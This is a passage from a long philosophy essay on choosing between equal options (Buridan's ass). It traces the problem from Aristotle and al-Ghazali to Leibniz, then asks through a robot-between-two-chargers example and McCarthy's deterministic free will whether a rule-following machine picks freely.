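# Can a Deterministic Machine Choose Freely Between Equal Alternatives?

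## The old problem of choosing between two equal things

For more than two thousand years philosophers have argued about what an agent does when it must take one of two things and nothing favours either. A simple modern case is a robot with a low battery, standing halfway between two identical chargers. Its program scores each charger by its distance and how long charging would take there, then sends the robot to the one with the higher score. The scores are equal, but the robot still drives to the left-hand charger and plugs itself in. Has it chosen that charger, and if so, did it choose freely?

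If the left-hand charger had been a metre closer, few people would ask whether the machine chose freely, because the distance and the program together would explain the whole trip. Philosophy Now's *Why Buridan's Ass Doesn't Starve* makes the same point about a donkey that has a reason to go one way. Its hunger and the food may be enough to pull it along, so free will isn't needed to explain where it goes. On this view, to know whether they are really free, a person has to look at a case in which no reason is stronger than any other, which is why such an odd situation has held so much attention for so long.

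### Determinism and free will

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. A deterministic machine is one whose present state and input fix its next state and output. The robot is such a machine, so if it were put back in exactly the same state, in front of exactly the same chargers, it would turn left again. A machine can be deterministic in this sense, or very nearly so, even if determinism is false of the world as a whole, so we can ask about the robot without first settling whether determinism is true.

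Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. Compatibilists usually look for freedom in how an action comes about, for example in whether it comes from the person's own wants and thinking rather than from a threat or a shove. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians (the term is unrelated to politics here), hold that people do have free will and that determinism is therefore false. Other incompatibilists conclude that nobody has free will.

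Most philosophers are compatibilists. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. According to PhilPapers' results page *Free will*, 1,758 of them responded to the question on free will. About 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% libertarianism and 11% the view that there is no free will. Nearly 5% were undecided, and smaller groups wanted a combination of views or found the question too unclear to answer. Opinion had changed little since the first survey in 2009. In the comparable figures, compatibilism went from 59% to 63%, libertarianism from 14% to 13%, and the denial of free will from 12% to 10%.

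A majority for compatibilism does not settle whether the robot chose freely. Compatibilists hold only that following fixed rules does not rule freedom out. They still have to ask whether the robot has whatever else freedom requires, which a thermostat, though it also follows fixed rules, presumably lacks. Incompatibilism is strictly a view about the whole world, not single machines, but most incompatibilists would apply it to the robot and say that if its state and input fixed the left turn, the turn was not free, even though the scores were equal.

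### The earth, the hungry man and the two dates

The example began in astronomy. In *On the Heavens*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle asks why the earth stays where it is when any loose piece of it falls. One answer, from Anaximander, a Greek thinker who lived about two centuries earlier, was that the earth sits at the centre and stands in the same relation to every point at the edge. It therefore has no reason to move in one direction rather than another, and since it cannot move in opposite directions at once, it stays still. Aristotle compares this reasoning to the arguments that a hair under a perfectly even pull will never break, however hard the pull, and that a man who is very hungry and just as thirsty, at equal distances from food and drink, has to stay where he is.

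Aristotle calls Anaximander's view ingenious but untrue. He objects that anything placed at the centre would stand in the same relation to the edge, yet fire placed there would move outwards. It would do so without favouring a side, because each portion would head for its own part of the edge. Balance on every side therefore does not guarantee rest, since a body can spread out evenly. The hungry man cannot send half of himself to the food and half to the drink. But Aristotle mentions him only in passing, to illustrate an argument about the earth, and draws no lesson from him about human freedom.

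In *Tahafut al-Falasifa* ("The Incoherence of the Philosophers"), the Persian theologian al-Ghazali (1058–1111) set out to refute philosophers who held that the world had always existed. One of their arguments was that if the world had a beginning, God's will must have settled on one moment for it. But all moments were alike in their relation to that will, and nothing can distinguish one thing from another just like it unless some feature sets them apart. They concluded that nothing could have settled the beginning at one moment rather than another, so the world never began.

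Al-Ghazali rejects the premise about like things. He answers that will is an attribute whose function is to distinguish a thing from its like. God's power could not do this alone, because it extends equally to both of two opposites, so something else must single one out. Since distinguishing like things is what the will does, he thinks it is a mistake to ask why it took one of them, just as it is a mistake to ask why knowledge takes in what is known.

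Al-Ghazali's opponents, whose side of the debate he also writes, find such an attribute self-contradictory, and they give an everyday example. A thirsty man has two glasses of water in front of him that serve his purpose equally well. They maintain that he cannot take either unless it seems prettier or lighter to him, stands nearer to his right hand, or has some other cause in its favour, "apparent or invisible". Al-Ghazali first replies that God's will need not resemble ours, any more than God's knowledge does. He then argues that even a human will can choose between equals. In his example, a man who is fond of dates has two in front of him and cannot take both, and neither date is prettier, nearer or better in any other way. Someone who denies that the man can simply take one must say either that the dates could never be equal for his purpose or that he will gaze at them helplessly for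 ever. Al-Ghazali calls the first answer nonsense, because anybody can suppose that the dates are equal, and the second absurd.

Al-Ghazali's example of the two dates doesn't establish as much as he wanted. Nearly everyone will agree that a man with two dates in reach eats one, but al-Ghazali's opponents had already allowed for unseen causes, and supposing those causes absent doesn't tell us what the man would do without them. Al-Ghazali has a stronger argument against the philosophers, based on their own astronomy. They taught that the outermost heaven is a uniform sphere turning on two fixed poles, though any two opposite points on such a sphere could have served as its poles. They also taught that the highest sphere turns from east to west and the one below it from west to east, though the reverse arrangement would have had the same results. If something settled the poles and the directions,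 then something did distinguish like from like, and the philosophers could not call that impossible when it came to the beginning of the world. This argument works only against people who accept that picture of the heavens, as his opponents did. Some eighty years later, the Andalusian philosopher Ibn Rushd, known in Latin as Averroes, answered al-Ghazali's book with *The Incoherence of the Incoherence*, in which he took the other side on choice between equals.

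### The donkey, Spinoza and Leibniz

The problem is now called Buridan's ass, after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher and rector of the University of Paris. In the usual version, a donkey stands midway between two identical piles of hay, or between hay and water, and dies because it has no reason to go to one before the other. The name is a mistake, as Nicholas Rescher argued in *Choice without preference* (1959–60), a history of the problem and a study of its logic. Buridan did write about an animal in this position, but *Philosophy by the Way* (2017) points out that it was a dog. He added that the reasoning about the dog seemed false to him, as did what people said about the earth, so he was still discussing Aristotle's question.

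Nobody knows who introduced the donkey. Odorowski (2025), in *Leibniz i Clarke*, traces its link with Buridan's moral philosophy to the dictionary that the French scholar Pierre Bayle published in 1697, although Spinoza's *Ethics* had mentioned Buridan's donkey in 1677. The name probably stuck because a donkey that dies between two equal piles of hay mocks a doctrine Buridan did hold. He taught that a person who faces two courses of action must choose the greater good, unless ignorance or some obstacle gets in the way.

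In *Ethics*, the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza argues that the mind has no free will because every act of will has a cause, which has its own cause, and so on without end. He then considers an objection: what would happen to a man stuck, like the donkey, between two equal options? If Spinoza answers that the man would die, he seems to be describing an ass, or a statue of a man. If he answers that the man would not die, then the man determines himself, and so has the power that Spinoza denies.

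Spinoza grants "entirely" that a man would die if he perceived nothing but his hunger and thirst and food and drink at equal distances from him. On whether we should count such a person as an ass, Spinoza says he does not know, just as he does not know what to think of someone who hangs himself, or of children, fools and madmen. No actual person perceives so little, so Spinoza can accept that the imagined man would die without predicting that anyone really placed between food and drink will.

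Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, denied that the situation could arise. He held that nothing happens without a sufficient reason, and defended this principle in letters he exchanged with the English theologian Samuel Clarke in 1715 and 1716. *Mr. Leibnitz's Fourth Paper* argues that where things are absolutely indifferent there is no foundation for choice, and that a will without any motive is a fiction. Leibniz gives the example of three bodies, equal and perfectly alike. The order in which God set them would make no difference, so God, who does nothing without wisdom, would never set them in any order. Leibniz infers that God makes no such bodies. His third letter to Clarke (Feb. 25, 1716) applies the point to people as well, calling such indifference "absolutely chimerical, even in creatures". He explained how a person chooses between two equal goods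 by saying that we constantly have small perceptions too faint to notice, which tip us one way even when we believe that nothing does.

Leibniz still believed in free will. In his fifth letter, which the *Leibniz-Clarke papers* give in modernised English, he maintains that a motive inclines a person without making the act absolutely necessary, and that the most perfect freedom is to act in the best way without hindrance. Clarke thought this view gave up freedom. The 1717 edition of their letters contains the objection that Leibniz's principle treats motives as weights and an intelligent agent as a pair of scales, which cannot tip when both sides carry the same load. The English theologian and hymn writer Isaac Watts held that when two perfectly equal things are before the will, it settles on one "merely because it will". To refute him, he wrote, someone would have to prove that no two of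 the countless possible means to an end are ever equal, and he thought no one could.

The quarrel comes down to three statements, each of them plausible, which cannot all be true:

- An agent takes one of two options only if something favours that option.
- It can happen that nothing favours either option.
- An agent that needs one of two options, and can reach both, always takes one.

Al-Ghazali, Clarke and Watts give up the demand that something favour the option taken. Leibniz denies that any options are perfectly equal. Spinoza accepts that the agent would starve. These different responses also explain how people came to use one story for opposite ends. Believers in a will that needs no deciding reason use it as a proof, arguing that the man obviously eats, so he has such a will. The donkey version is meant to ridicule anyone who thinks that the stronger reason always decides. Leibniz,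 with his talk of fictions and chimeras, used the same balanced case to ridicule the will that al-Ghazali had tried to prove.

### Three claims about the robot

Al-Ghazali and Watts both attributed the power to choose between equal things to a will, human or divine. The robot between its chargers revives the dispute with a program in place of a will. When the robot turns left, it does what philosophers now call picking, or taking one of several options without a reason to prefer it to the others. People who discuss such machines disagree about three claims.

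One claim is that the robot chooses freely. It compares two courses of action and takes one, although the comparison favours neither. According to this claim, that is already a simple form of free will, even though the robot follows fixed rules.

A rival claim is that the robot is only responding to a hidden difference. The program scores the chargers equally, but something else sent the robot left, perhaps a slightly worn wheel or the order in which the program lists the chargers. Anyone who knew about it could have predicted the turn.

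The remaining claim is about an imagined robot for which left and right are exactly alike in the chargers, the room, and every part of its body and program. If such a robot followed fixed rules, it could not go to either charger.

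## What it means for two options to be equal

People who disagree about whether the robot chose freely often have different kinds of equality in mind. Those who think it did usually mean that the robot gave both options the same score, while those who think it could not have moved imagine a room in which everything on the left mirrors everything on the right. The robot can score the options equally even if the room is not symmetrical, so the two sides may be discussing different situations.

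### Four kinds of equality

Suppose the robot's program gives every charger 100 points, then subtracts one point for each metre of distance and one for each minute of charging. Both chargers are 10 metres away and would need 50 minutes, so both score 40. Being equal in the robot's evaluation is enough for a tie, even if the chargers are not alike. If an engineer replaced the right-hand one with a faster model 20 metres away that needed only 40 minutes, it would also score 40, and the robot would face a tie between two chargers it could easily tell apart.

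Options can also be equal in the sense that the agent knows of no difference between them. There may still be one, such as a loose cable that the robot's sensors cannot detect. Conversely, Chislenko (2016) points out in *Intention and Normative Belief* that a man who wrongly believes one of two identical dates is tastier has no tie to resolve. Chislenko therefore defines these cases by what the agent believes. The agent may see differences between the options, as long as it thinks none of them affects which one it ought to take. Two bales of hay labeled "8713" and "8731" would still leave the donkey stuck. Chislenko leaves open whether anyone could have two things in mind without believing that they differ in some way, even if only because one lies farther west. The robot has the same difficulty, since it must keep a record of each charger to compare them and needs some way to tell the records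 apart.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not exactly equal. She calls such options "on a par". A career in law and a career in music might be on a par for someone with a talent for both.

Two options are perfectly symmetric when swapping them would leave the agent, its surroundings and the laws of physics unchanged. Leibniz had this symmetry in mind when he wrote, in a passage of his *Theodicy* that Chislenko quotes, that no plane through the middle of the ass could cut the universe into two halves exactly alike. He may well have been right, but the robot's options can tie without perfect symmetry. Two scores of 40 are equal even if the robot's left wheel is worn, the room has a window on only one side, and the program lists the left-hand charger first. Any of these could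 send the robot left without changing either score.

Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, makes a similar point about people. A shopper choosing between two cans of soup compares how much they want each one, not how much each weighs, so they can want both equally even if one holds slightly more soup. Two options can therefore have equal scores without being symmetric. Symmetry does guarantee equal scores, because if swapping the chargers would change nothing, it would not change their scores. So a proof that perfect symmetry never occurs would not show that ties never occur.

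### The small-improvement test

Chang's case for parity starts from a test that other philosophers had already used to argue that some things cannot be compared. The test involves two options, A and B, neither of which the agent ranks above the other, and A+, a slightly better version of A. If A and B are exactly equal, anything better than A is better than B, so A+ must rank above B.

The robot's chargers pass this test. If an engineer cuts the left-hand charger's time from 50 minutes to 49, its score rises to 41 while the other's stays at 40, which breaks the tie. Suppose instead that a woman is offered two jobs, one as a nurse and one as a piano teacher, each at 40,000 a year, and she ranks neither above the other. The hospital then raises its offer to 40,500. She likes this better than its first offer but still does not rank nursing above teaching. If the original offers had been exactly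 equal for her, the extra 500 would have made her prefer nursing, just as one extra point put the left-hand charger ahead. So the original offers were not equal, even though neither was better, and must have been either on a par or incomparable.

The agent's evaluation must register the improvement. If the engineer saves only a few seconds, a robot that rounds to whole minutes will still score both chargers at 40. This tie persists because the robot does not rank the improved charger above the old one, so it is not evidence for or against parity. The improvement must also be small, because an offer of 90,000 might persuade the woman to choose nursing even if the two jobs had been on a par at 40,000.

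A machine can fail the test as well. Suppose the robot had a different program, one that ranks a charger above another only if it is at least as good in both charging time and battery wear, and better in one of them. The left-hand charger takes 50 minutes and causes three units of wear, while the right-hand one takes 60 minutes and causes two, so neither ranks higher. Cutting the left-hand time to 49 minutes doesn't change this, because that charger still causes more wear. The chargers are tied but not equal, since the program has no rule for trading minutes against wear.

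Chang argues that some such options are on a par, not beyond comparison. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo as creative artists. Neither seems better, and a slightly better Mozart would not clearly surpass Michelangelo. But Mozart was plainly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. Chang then considers a line of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that runs from the hopeless one up to Michelangelo. She thinks it implausible that one small step in skill could turn a sculptor we can compare with Mozart into one we can't. If she is right, we can compare Mozart with Michelangelo even though neither is better and they are not equal. Critics reply that arguments by small steps are unreliable, since the same reasoning would show that a man who loses his hair one strand at a time never goes bald. Some think that "better" is merely vague in these cases, while others think that one option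 is better but we don't know which.

When a shopper takes the blue umbrella, an observer cannot tell from her choice whether she was indifferent to the colour or unable to decide. Gerasimou (2021) raises this problem for economists, who often work from records of what people chose. Once they allow that a person's preferences may have gaps, it is unclear how they could use such records to distinguish indifference from indecision.

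Champagne sees no need to separate a tie between two identical soup cans from a tie between a can and a banana, because we can adjust the options until the agent wants both equally. The woman with two job offers is a problem for this view. She ranks neither job higher whether the hospital offers 40,000 or 40,500, so no single salary makes her want both equally.

### Picking and choosing

The distinction between picking and choosing comes from *Picking and Choosing*, a 1977 paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. In their sense, a person chooses when her preference for one option determines which she takes. She picks, as Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, when she is indifferent between the options. One customer may choose from a shelf of hats while another picks from the same shelf, and a friend's advice can turn a pick into a choice.

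Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser offer supermarkets as evidence that such situations occur in ordinary life. A shopper who wants tomato soup passes over the dented cans and those at the back, still has at least two that seem equally good, and takes one. Leibniz would say that some faint perception drew her to it. Even if one did, she never noticed it, so it was not her reason for taking that can, and she still picked it.

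If the shopper tosses a coin to avoid picking, she must first decide which can heads stands for, and she has no more reason for one arrangement than for the other. A second toss to settle that would raise the same problem. The difficulty remains even if, as the American philosopher Donald Davidson thought, a coin toss can supply a trivial reason for preferring one option. Rescher proposed a standing policy, such as always taking the first option mentioned, but a person could equally well adopt a policy of taking the last. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser conclude that somebody who tries to replace every pick with a choice will still have to pick at some point. They also suggest that if people select their basic values at all, they can only pick them, because they would have no further values by which to choose.

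The argument about coins and policies is convincing for someone who has to settle on a method for herself, but the robot can start with a method already in place. If its program contains the line "when scores are equal, go left", the robot never has to decide between that policy and its opposite. An engineer made that decision, probably by picking. But a program can also break ties without anyone having picked a policy. Many programs search a list from the top and replace the best option so far only when they find a higher score. Such a program keeps the left-hand charger because it comes first in the list and the other charger's score, also 40, is not higher. The engineer may never have thought about ties.

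Picking seems appropriate for soup and chargers, but much less so for options on a par. Chislenko discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the French Resistance, and could not compare the two. It would be strange to tell him to take whichever came to mind first. In *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends*, Annalisa Costella argues that a choice is hard when the person has no overall reason to prefer one option and the options are ultimate ends. She thinks this explains why people consider it wrong to settle such a choice arbitrarily. Ullmann-Margalit reached a related conclusion in *Opting*, proposing that standard decision theory applies mainly to medium-sized decisions and that very small and very large ones need separate treatment.

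### Acting without a reason for this one

Many philosophers since Plato have thought that people act only for the sake of something they see as good. Chislenko defends an especially strong version of this view, on which intending to do something is the same as believing that one ought to do it. Ties are an obvious problem for this version. A man choosing between two equally good dates can intend to take the left one without believing that he ought to take it rather than the other, so his intention seems not to be a belief about what he ought to do.

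A theory could require only that the chosen act be at least as desirable as its alternatives, rather than more desirable than all of them. Ulatowski (2021), in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass*, draws this distinction while discussing Davidson's view that a person who intends an act has made a judgement in its favour. Under the strong rule, "go to a charger only if it scores higher than every other option", the robot stays where it is until its battery runs out. Under the weak rule, "go to a charger if nothing scores higher", it may go to either. But the weak rule allows right just as much as left, so it cannot explain why the robot went left.

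A natural reply is that the robot has a reason to go to one of the chargers, though no reason to choose one over the other. Going to either scores 40, so if standing still scores zero, it would be foolish not to go. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster made a similar proposal about a person who likes a red and a blue umbrella equally and prefers both to a raincoat. If we treat the two umbrellas as a single option, "an umbrella", that option clearly wins. Champagne objects that we could just as well group the umbrellas with the raincoat as "things that keep off the rain", and that the person in any case sees two umbrellas, not one. The first objection is easily met by grouping only the options that tie for the highest score. The second is harder to meet, because a robot cannot drive to "a charger" without driving to one of the two.

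*The Beliefs and Intentions of Buridan's Ass* (Dellsén and Sharadin, 2017) makes this reply more exact by arguing that intentions, like beliefs, come in degrees. A father may intend very strongly to buy his daughter a present, and less strongly to buy her a book. On this account, the donkey should have a very strong intention to go to one bale or the other, and equally strong intentions to go left and to go right. Going left is rational as long as the intention to go left is at least as strong as the intention to go right. This explains why a donkey that goes left has done nothing irrational, but not what makes it go left when the two intentions are equal. A robot with equal motor commands for both directions would still need something to select one.

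In *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?*, Weintraub (2012) usefully separates the question of whether the donkey can choose a bale when neither is better from the question of whether it would be reasonable to do so without a sufficient reason. She answers yes to both. The robot supports her first answer, since it goes to a charger when the scores are tied, though people dispute whether this is a choice. It also supports her second, because a robot that waited for a higher score would lose its charge for nothing.

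If the robot has no evidence about which charger is quicker, it would be wrong to conclude that the left-hand one is, but it would not be wrong to drive there. Weintraub takes this to be a real difference between reasons for belief and reasons for action. Dellsén and Sharadin deny the difference because they compare belief with intention rather than with action. They think the donkey should not intend one side more strongly than the other, just as it should not believe, without evidence, that one side has more hay.

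#### Letting the body begin

Chislenko offers his own explanation of how the man gets his date, one that keeps the strict theory of intention. The man believes that he ought to have a date and that he has no way to favour either, so he decides to let himself act without intention, as people do when they hum, doodle or pace while thinking of something else. His hand starts to move, say to the left. The left date is now closer, so he can believe that he ought to take it, and he finishes the movement on purpose. Chislenko used to do something similar as a student when he sat by a river to clear his mind. He resolved not to leave until he noticed that he had already stood up and started walking.

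An engineer could program the robot to let its wheels roll freely for a moment when the scores are equal. If they carry it half a metre to the left, the left-hand charger is 9.5 metres away and the other 10.5, so the scores become 40.5 and 39.5, and the robot can apply its ordinary rule. Chislenko's account allows for such an agent, at least in principle, since he uses "person" for any being capable of intention and belief, whatever its physical kind. Letting the wheels roll would not help a robot in perfect symmetry, because they would have no more tendency to roll one way than the other.

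Chislenko's account is less convincing as a description of people. He raises the worry that a shopper who grabs a can does not seem to decide to act without intention, notice her hand moving and then follow through. He also admits that people seem able to settle on a particular card before they reach for it. He can answer that the unintended part was a thought rather than a movement, since he counts silently picking a number as picking. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser offer a simpler explanation, in which a person's attention happens to fall on one can and nothing draws her away from it. Chislenko replies that she might still wonder whether to rely on her attention, and how. Shoppers rarely wonder about this, so his reply matters mostly because his theory has to cover every possible intention.

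#### A power to pick

Champagne thinks these attempts to save the rule of reason are unnecessary. People do not freeze in front of shelves, so either their preferences are never exactly balanced or they have a non-rational power, such as the will, that lets them act when they are. He considers the belief that preferences never balance mostly dogma. If an experimenter tells the shopper that one can weighs slightly less, she may come to prefer the other, but this changes her situation and does not explain what she would have done without that information. Unconscious influences do not help either, in his view, since they could pull equally in both directions. He concludes that we should accept a power to pick, and he is willing to call its acts self-caused.

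The robot is a counterexample to the claim that an act must be self-caused if the preferences behind it are balanced. Its scores for the chargers are equal, but it still turns towards one of them because of the order in which they are listed. Champagne says that adding a hidden cause like this would turn picking into choosing, but that confuses causes with reasons. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, describes picking as falling back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. The list order is such a process, because the robot's program doesn't treat being first as a reason to prefer a charger. People may have the power that Champagne describes, but their ability to pick between equal products in a supermarket is not evidence for it.

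### Whether picking can be free

If picking is only a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons, it is hard to see why it should count as a free act, since the same is true of a sneeze. René Descartes, in a passage that Champagne quotes, called the indifference he felt when no reason pushed him either way "the lowest grade of freedom". He thought it showed a lack of knowledge, and that if he always saw clearly what was true and good, he would be wholly free without ever having to deliberate. Chislenko's account of picking suggests something similar, though he does not draw this conclusion. If the man's hand starts to the left the way fingers drum on a table, his freedom lies in deciding to have a date and in finishing the movement, not in the turn to the left.

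Choosing may involve more than random picking, even when a person cannot tell which option is best. In *The Act of Choice*, Holton (2006) argues that we need choice because we often fail to judge which option is best, and that a choice is an act our earlier beliefs and desires do not determine. He considers this compatible with determinism, since something else could determine the act. He distinguishes choice from random picking because choosing often uses abilities that random picking does not. Chang, in later work, gives the person a larger role. She argues that when options are on a par, someone can commit herself to one of them and so create a reason for it that she did not have before. A would-be musician who commits herself to music then chooses it for a reason, though one partly of her own making.

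There is also a good case for calling such picks free. Suppose a thief sees two identical purses on a bench and takes the left-hand one. He had a reason to steal a purse but no reason to take that one rather than the other. Its owner can still blame him for stealing hers, and he could hardly reply that he freely stole a purse but did not freely steal that one. He also kept control of what he was doing, since he would have taken the other purse if he had noticed that the left-hand one was empty. A pick can therefore be free if freedom requires only that an agent be able to respond to reasons when there are any, but not if it requires that a reason settle what the agent does.

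Seeing an agent pick between two apparently equal options would not prove that it has free will. Even the Philosophy Now article that uses ties to test for freedom admits that thousands of donkeys eating their hay would not settle the matter, since the piles might not have been equally attractive. Proving that they were would not be enough either, because a donkey with no preference could still have a habit of turning left.

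The robot meets the same standard of control as the thief. If the right-hand charger became five minutes quicker while the robot was setting off to the left, a program that kept checking the scores would turn it around. If the robot's left turn was unfree because no reason favoured the left, then the thief's choice was unfree too, as is that of every shopper who takes one of two identical cans. Anyone who thinks the shopper acts freely but the robot doesn't needs a different objection, for example that the robot has no intentions of its own, or that fixed rules and its earlier state had already determined where it would go.

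## The argument that a rule-following machine chooses freely

Someone who believes that a shopper freely takes one of two identical cans could argue that the robot is just as free when it drives to the left-hand charger:

1. The robot represents two actions, going left and going right, as open to it.
2. Its evaluation favours neither action.
3. It performs one of them all the same.
4. Nothing outside the robot dictates which one.
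5. When a person freely takes one of two equal options, nothing more than this happens.
6. Therefore the robot freely takes the left-hand charger.

This argument is a reconstruction from claims that people have made for different purposes. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that some machines have a simple kind of free will even though they follow fixed rules, but he did not discuss ties. The equal scores and the left turn are part of the example, so they need no defence. The dispute is about whether the robot could ever have gone right, whether its engineer made the choice for it, and whether a person who picks between equal options does anything more than the robot does.

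### McCarthy's simple deterministic free will

McCarthy described a process with two parts. The first works out which actions are possible and what each would lead to, and the second chooses the most preferable one and does it. Any person, animal or machine that works like this has what he called simple deterministic free will, while one that reacts directly to its situation does not. Blinking to protect the eye is a direct reaction, so it isn't an exercise of free will. An animal that weighs the danger of an eye injury before pushing through some bushes is exercising free will, because it compares the consequences of going through and not going through.

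He called the theory simple because it does not require the agent to be conscious of having free will or able to talk about it, and because it omits praise and blame, which he thought needed more structure. He also let readers call the result "imitation free will" if their philosophical views ruled out anything stronger.

McCarthy wrote the theory in situation calculus, a logical language that AI researchers use to describe actions and their effects. In this language, Result(a, s) is the situation that would follow if the agent did action a in situation s. Facts about results do not settle which action the agent will do, so this half of the theory is nondeterministic. Another formula settles it:

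```
Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) =
    if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s))
    then a1 else a2
```

Choose returns a1 if the actor prefers the situation that a1 would produce to the one that a2 would produce, and a2 otherwise. Under a further formula, the actor does whatever Choose returns. The whole theory is then deterministic, but the single action that will occur is derived from a description that includes both actions.

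McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who can do A1 and end up with $2 million or do A2 and end up with $1 million. John prefers one situation to another if he has more wealth in it. He therefore prefers the result of A1, so Choose returns A1 and John does it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that a system must be complex to have free will. McCarthy disagreed, and suggested that greedy John might be about as simple as a system with free will can be.

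#### The same moves from a table

A typical tic-tac-toe program considers the moves open to it, so it has free will in this sense. But the game has so few positions that a programmer could store the right move for each one in a table. A program using the table would play identically, but McCarthy held that it would have no free will, because it would only look up its moves. Whether a system has simple deterministic free will therefore depends on its internal structure as well as its behaviour. McCarthy gave the real example of Ken Thompson's chess programs, which used tables to play endings with five or fewer pieces. A table for the full game would be impossibly large, so chess programs had to look ahead.

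Behaviour can still be evidence of structure. McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape pushes a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf. The prize then bounces off six baffles, each with two settings, giving 64 possible arrangements, and lands with either the ape or a rival. If an ape that had practised on 32 arrangements could handle the other 32 without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it was following the bounces in its mind rather than remembering answers.

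A tie would be useless in this experiment because the ape would get the prize whichever direction it chose, so nobody could tell whether it had thought ahead. By contrast, people who look for free will in ties think a choice is uninformative when the agent has a strong reason to go one way.

### A tie for greedy John

Suppose that A2 would also leave John with $2 million. He would be equally rich either way, so his greed no longer gives him a preference for the result of A1. He might still prefer one result for some other reason, because under the rule about wealth, being richer in a situation is sufficient for John to prefer it but not necessary. Taken strictly as logic, the theory now leaves open which action John will do.

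A working program has to return an action, so programmers commonly have it treat any preference it can't derive as false. The condition after "if" is then false, and Choose returns the action after "else", which is A2. If a programmer swaps A1 and A2 in the formula, Choose returns A1 instead.

| John's wealth after A1 | John's wealth after A2 | Result with A1 in first place | Result with A2 in first place |
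|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $1 million | A1 | A1 |
| $1 million | $2 million | A2 | A2 |
| $2 million | $2 million | A2 | A1 |

When one action makes John richer than the other, their order makes no difference. When they tie, the order determines which action is selected, even though John, his money and the two actions are the same in both columns. This happens because the formula selects the first action only if it is better than the second, and otherwise selects the second.

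The robot's program has the opposite bias, since it picks the first charger on its list when there is a tie. If an engineer replaced its list search with McCarthy's formula and kept the list in the same order, the robot would still score both chargers at 40 but would go right, so nobody could predict its choice from the scores alone.

McCarthy remarked that in his theory the choice between the two actions "is symmetric". He was comparing his view with Dennett's, on which freedom is largely the power to avoid things that would otherwise happen. On Dennett's view, there must be a normal course of events for the agent to depart from, whereas on McCarthy's neither action is the default. This is true when John has a preference, but in a tie the formula defaults to whichever action comes second. A programmer could remove the default by writing "do a1 if its result is preferable, and do a2 if its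 result is preferable", but then John would do neither action in a tie.

John still compares the results of his actions when they are equal, so he still has free will by McCarthy's definition. But the comparison shows only that either action will do. John then chooses A2 by a fixed response to a fixed condition, which is what McCarthy contrasted with free will. McCarthy's theory therefore gives good support to the claim that the robot freely went to a charger, but much weaker support to the claim that it freely went left. A defender could reply that the comparison and the default are parts of a single process, and that the robot's act can't be split in two any more than the purse thief's can.

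In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) sets a higher standard for free will than McCarthy does. A chess computer can be described as an agent choosing the best move, or as a device whose rule takes it from each position to the next. List thinks the second description explains the computer equally well, so he sees no need to credit the computer with free will. He would do so only for a system that we explain better by treating it as an agent that makes choices. He mentions the possible reply that the rule for the next position may still have to refer to the computer's goal.

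The robot probably fails List's test too, and the tie weakens its case further. Saying that it wanted to charge and compared the chargers explains why it went to one of them, but not why it went left. Its rule of keeping the first charger on its list unless another scores higher explains both.

### Whether going right was open to the robot

The reconstructed argument requires only that the robot represent both turns as open. Whether they really were open depends on what "open" means.

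In an earlier essay, McCarthy (2000) defined a sense of "can" that applies even to deterministic machines. To determine what one part of a machine can do, McCarthy imagines cutting its output lines and sending signals down them from outside. The part can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would, even if the part itself would never send that sequence.

He illustrated this with three connected devices that all start in state 0. At the first step, the first device sends the second a signal of 2, which puts it into state 2. Since the second device's state can never go down, it will never be in state 1. A signal of 1 would have put it there, so the first device can put the second in state 1 but won't. The third device can't put the second in state 1, because its signals only add to those of the first.

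By this definition the robot can go right. If someone cut the wires between its program and its wheels and sent the signal for a right turn, it would arrive at the right-hand charger. But the definition is so broad that a box that only sent the signal for "left" would also be able to go right if it were connected to the same wires. McCarthy accepted that ability in this sense depends on a part's place in the system rather than on what is inside it. He treated an agent's knowledge of what it can do as a separate aspect of free will, and this knowledge does depend on the agent's internal structure. The robot has a little of this knowledge because its program lists and scores both chargers, while the box has none.

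#### "Could" as a label in a planning program

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) explained the word "could" by describing a simple planning program. The program starts from the present state and collects all the states it has found a way to reach. If it has found a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it marks Berkeley as reachable from San Jose. Once it has marked the goal as reachable, it has a plan. The program must start with its basic actions already marked as reachable, or it would have nothing to build plans from.

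Yudkowsky proposes that "I could do it" expresses this mark. The mark is part of the planner's map of the world, and he thinks people go wrong when they treat it as a feature of the world itself. A planner needs the mark because it finds out what it will do only by supposing that it takes each action in turn and comparing the results. All but one of these suppositions will be false, but the planner can't know which one is true until it has finished.

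On this account, a man can truthfully say that he could jump off a cliff even if physics guarantees that he won't. He means that he would jump if he chose to, which can be true even if physics guarantees that he won't choose to. Yudkowsky recommends spelling this out as "I could reach state X by taking action Y, if I wanted".

This explains well why a deterministic robot has to represent more than one action as open. It doesn't show that every machine that acts well must do so, since McCarthy's tic-tac-toe table produces good moves without considering alternatives. The words "if I wanted" also fit ties badly. If the robot had scored the right-hand charger at 41, it would have gone right, so it could have gone right if it had wanted to. But in the actual tie, a different order in the list would have sent it right without any change in what it wanted.

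#### Options without causes

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz finds it odd that when we evaluate an option, we consider what would follow from it but ignore what would have led to it. In one example, Jack can take a bus into town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody would advise him to hire it on the grounds that he would then be immensely rich. We treat the choice as if it came into the world from outside, with effects but no causes, although we know that choices have causes.

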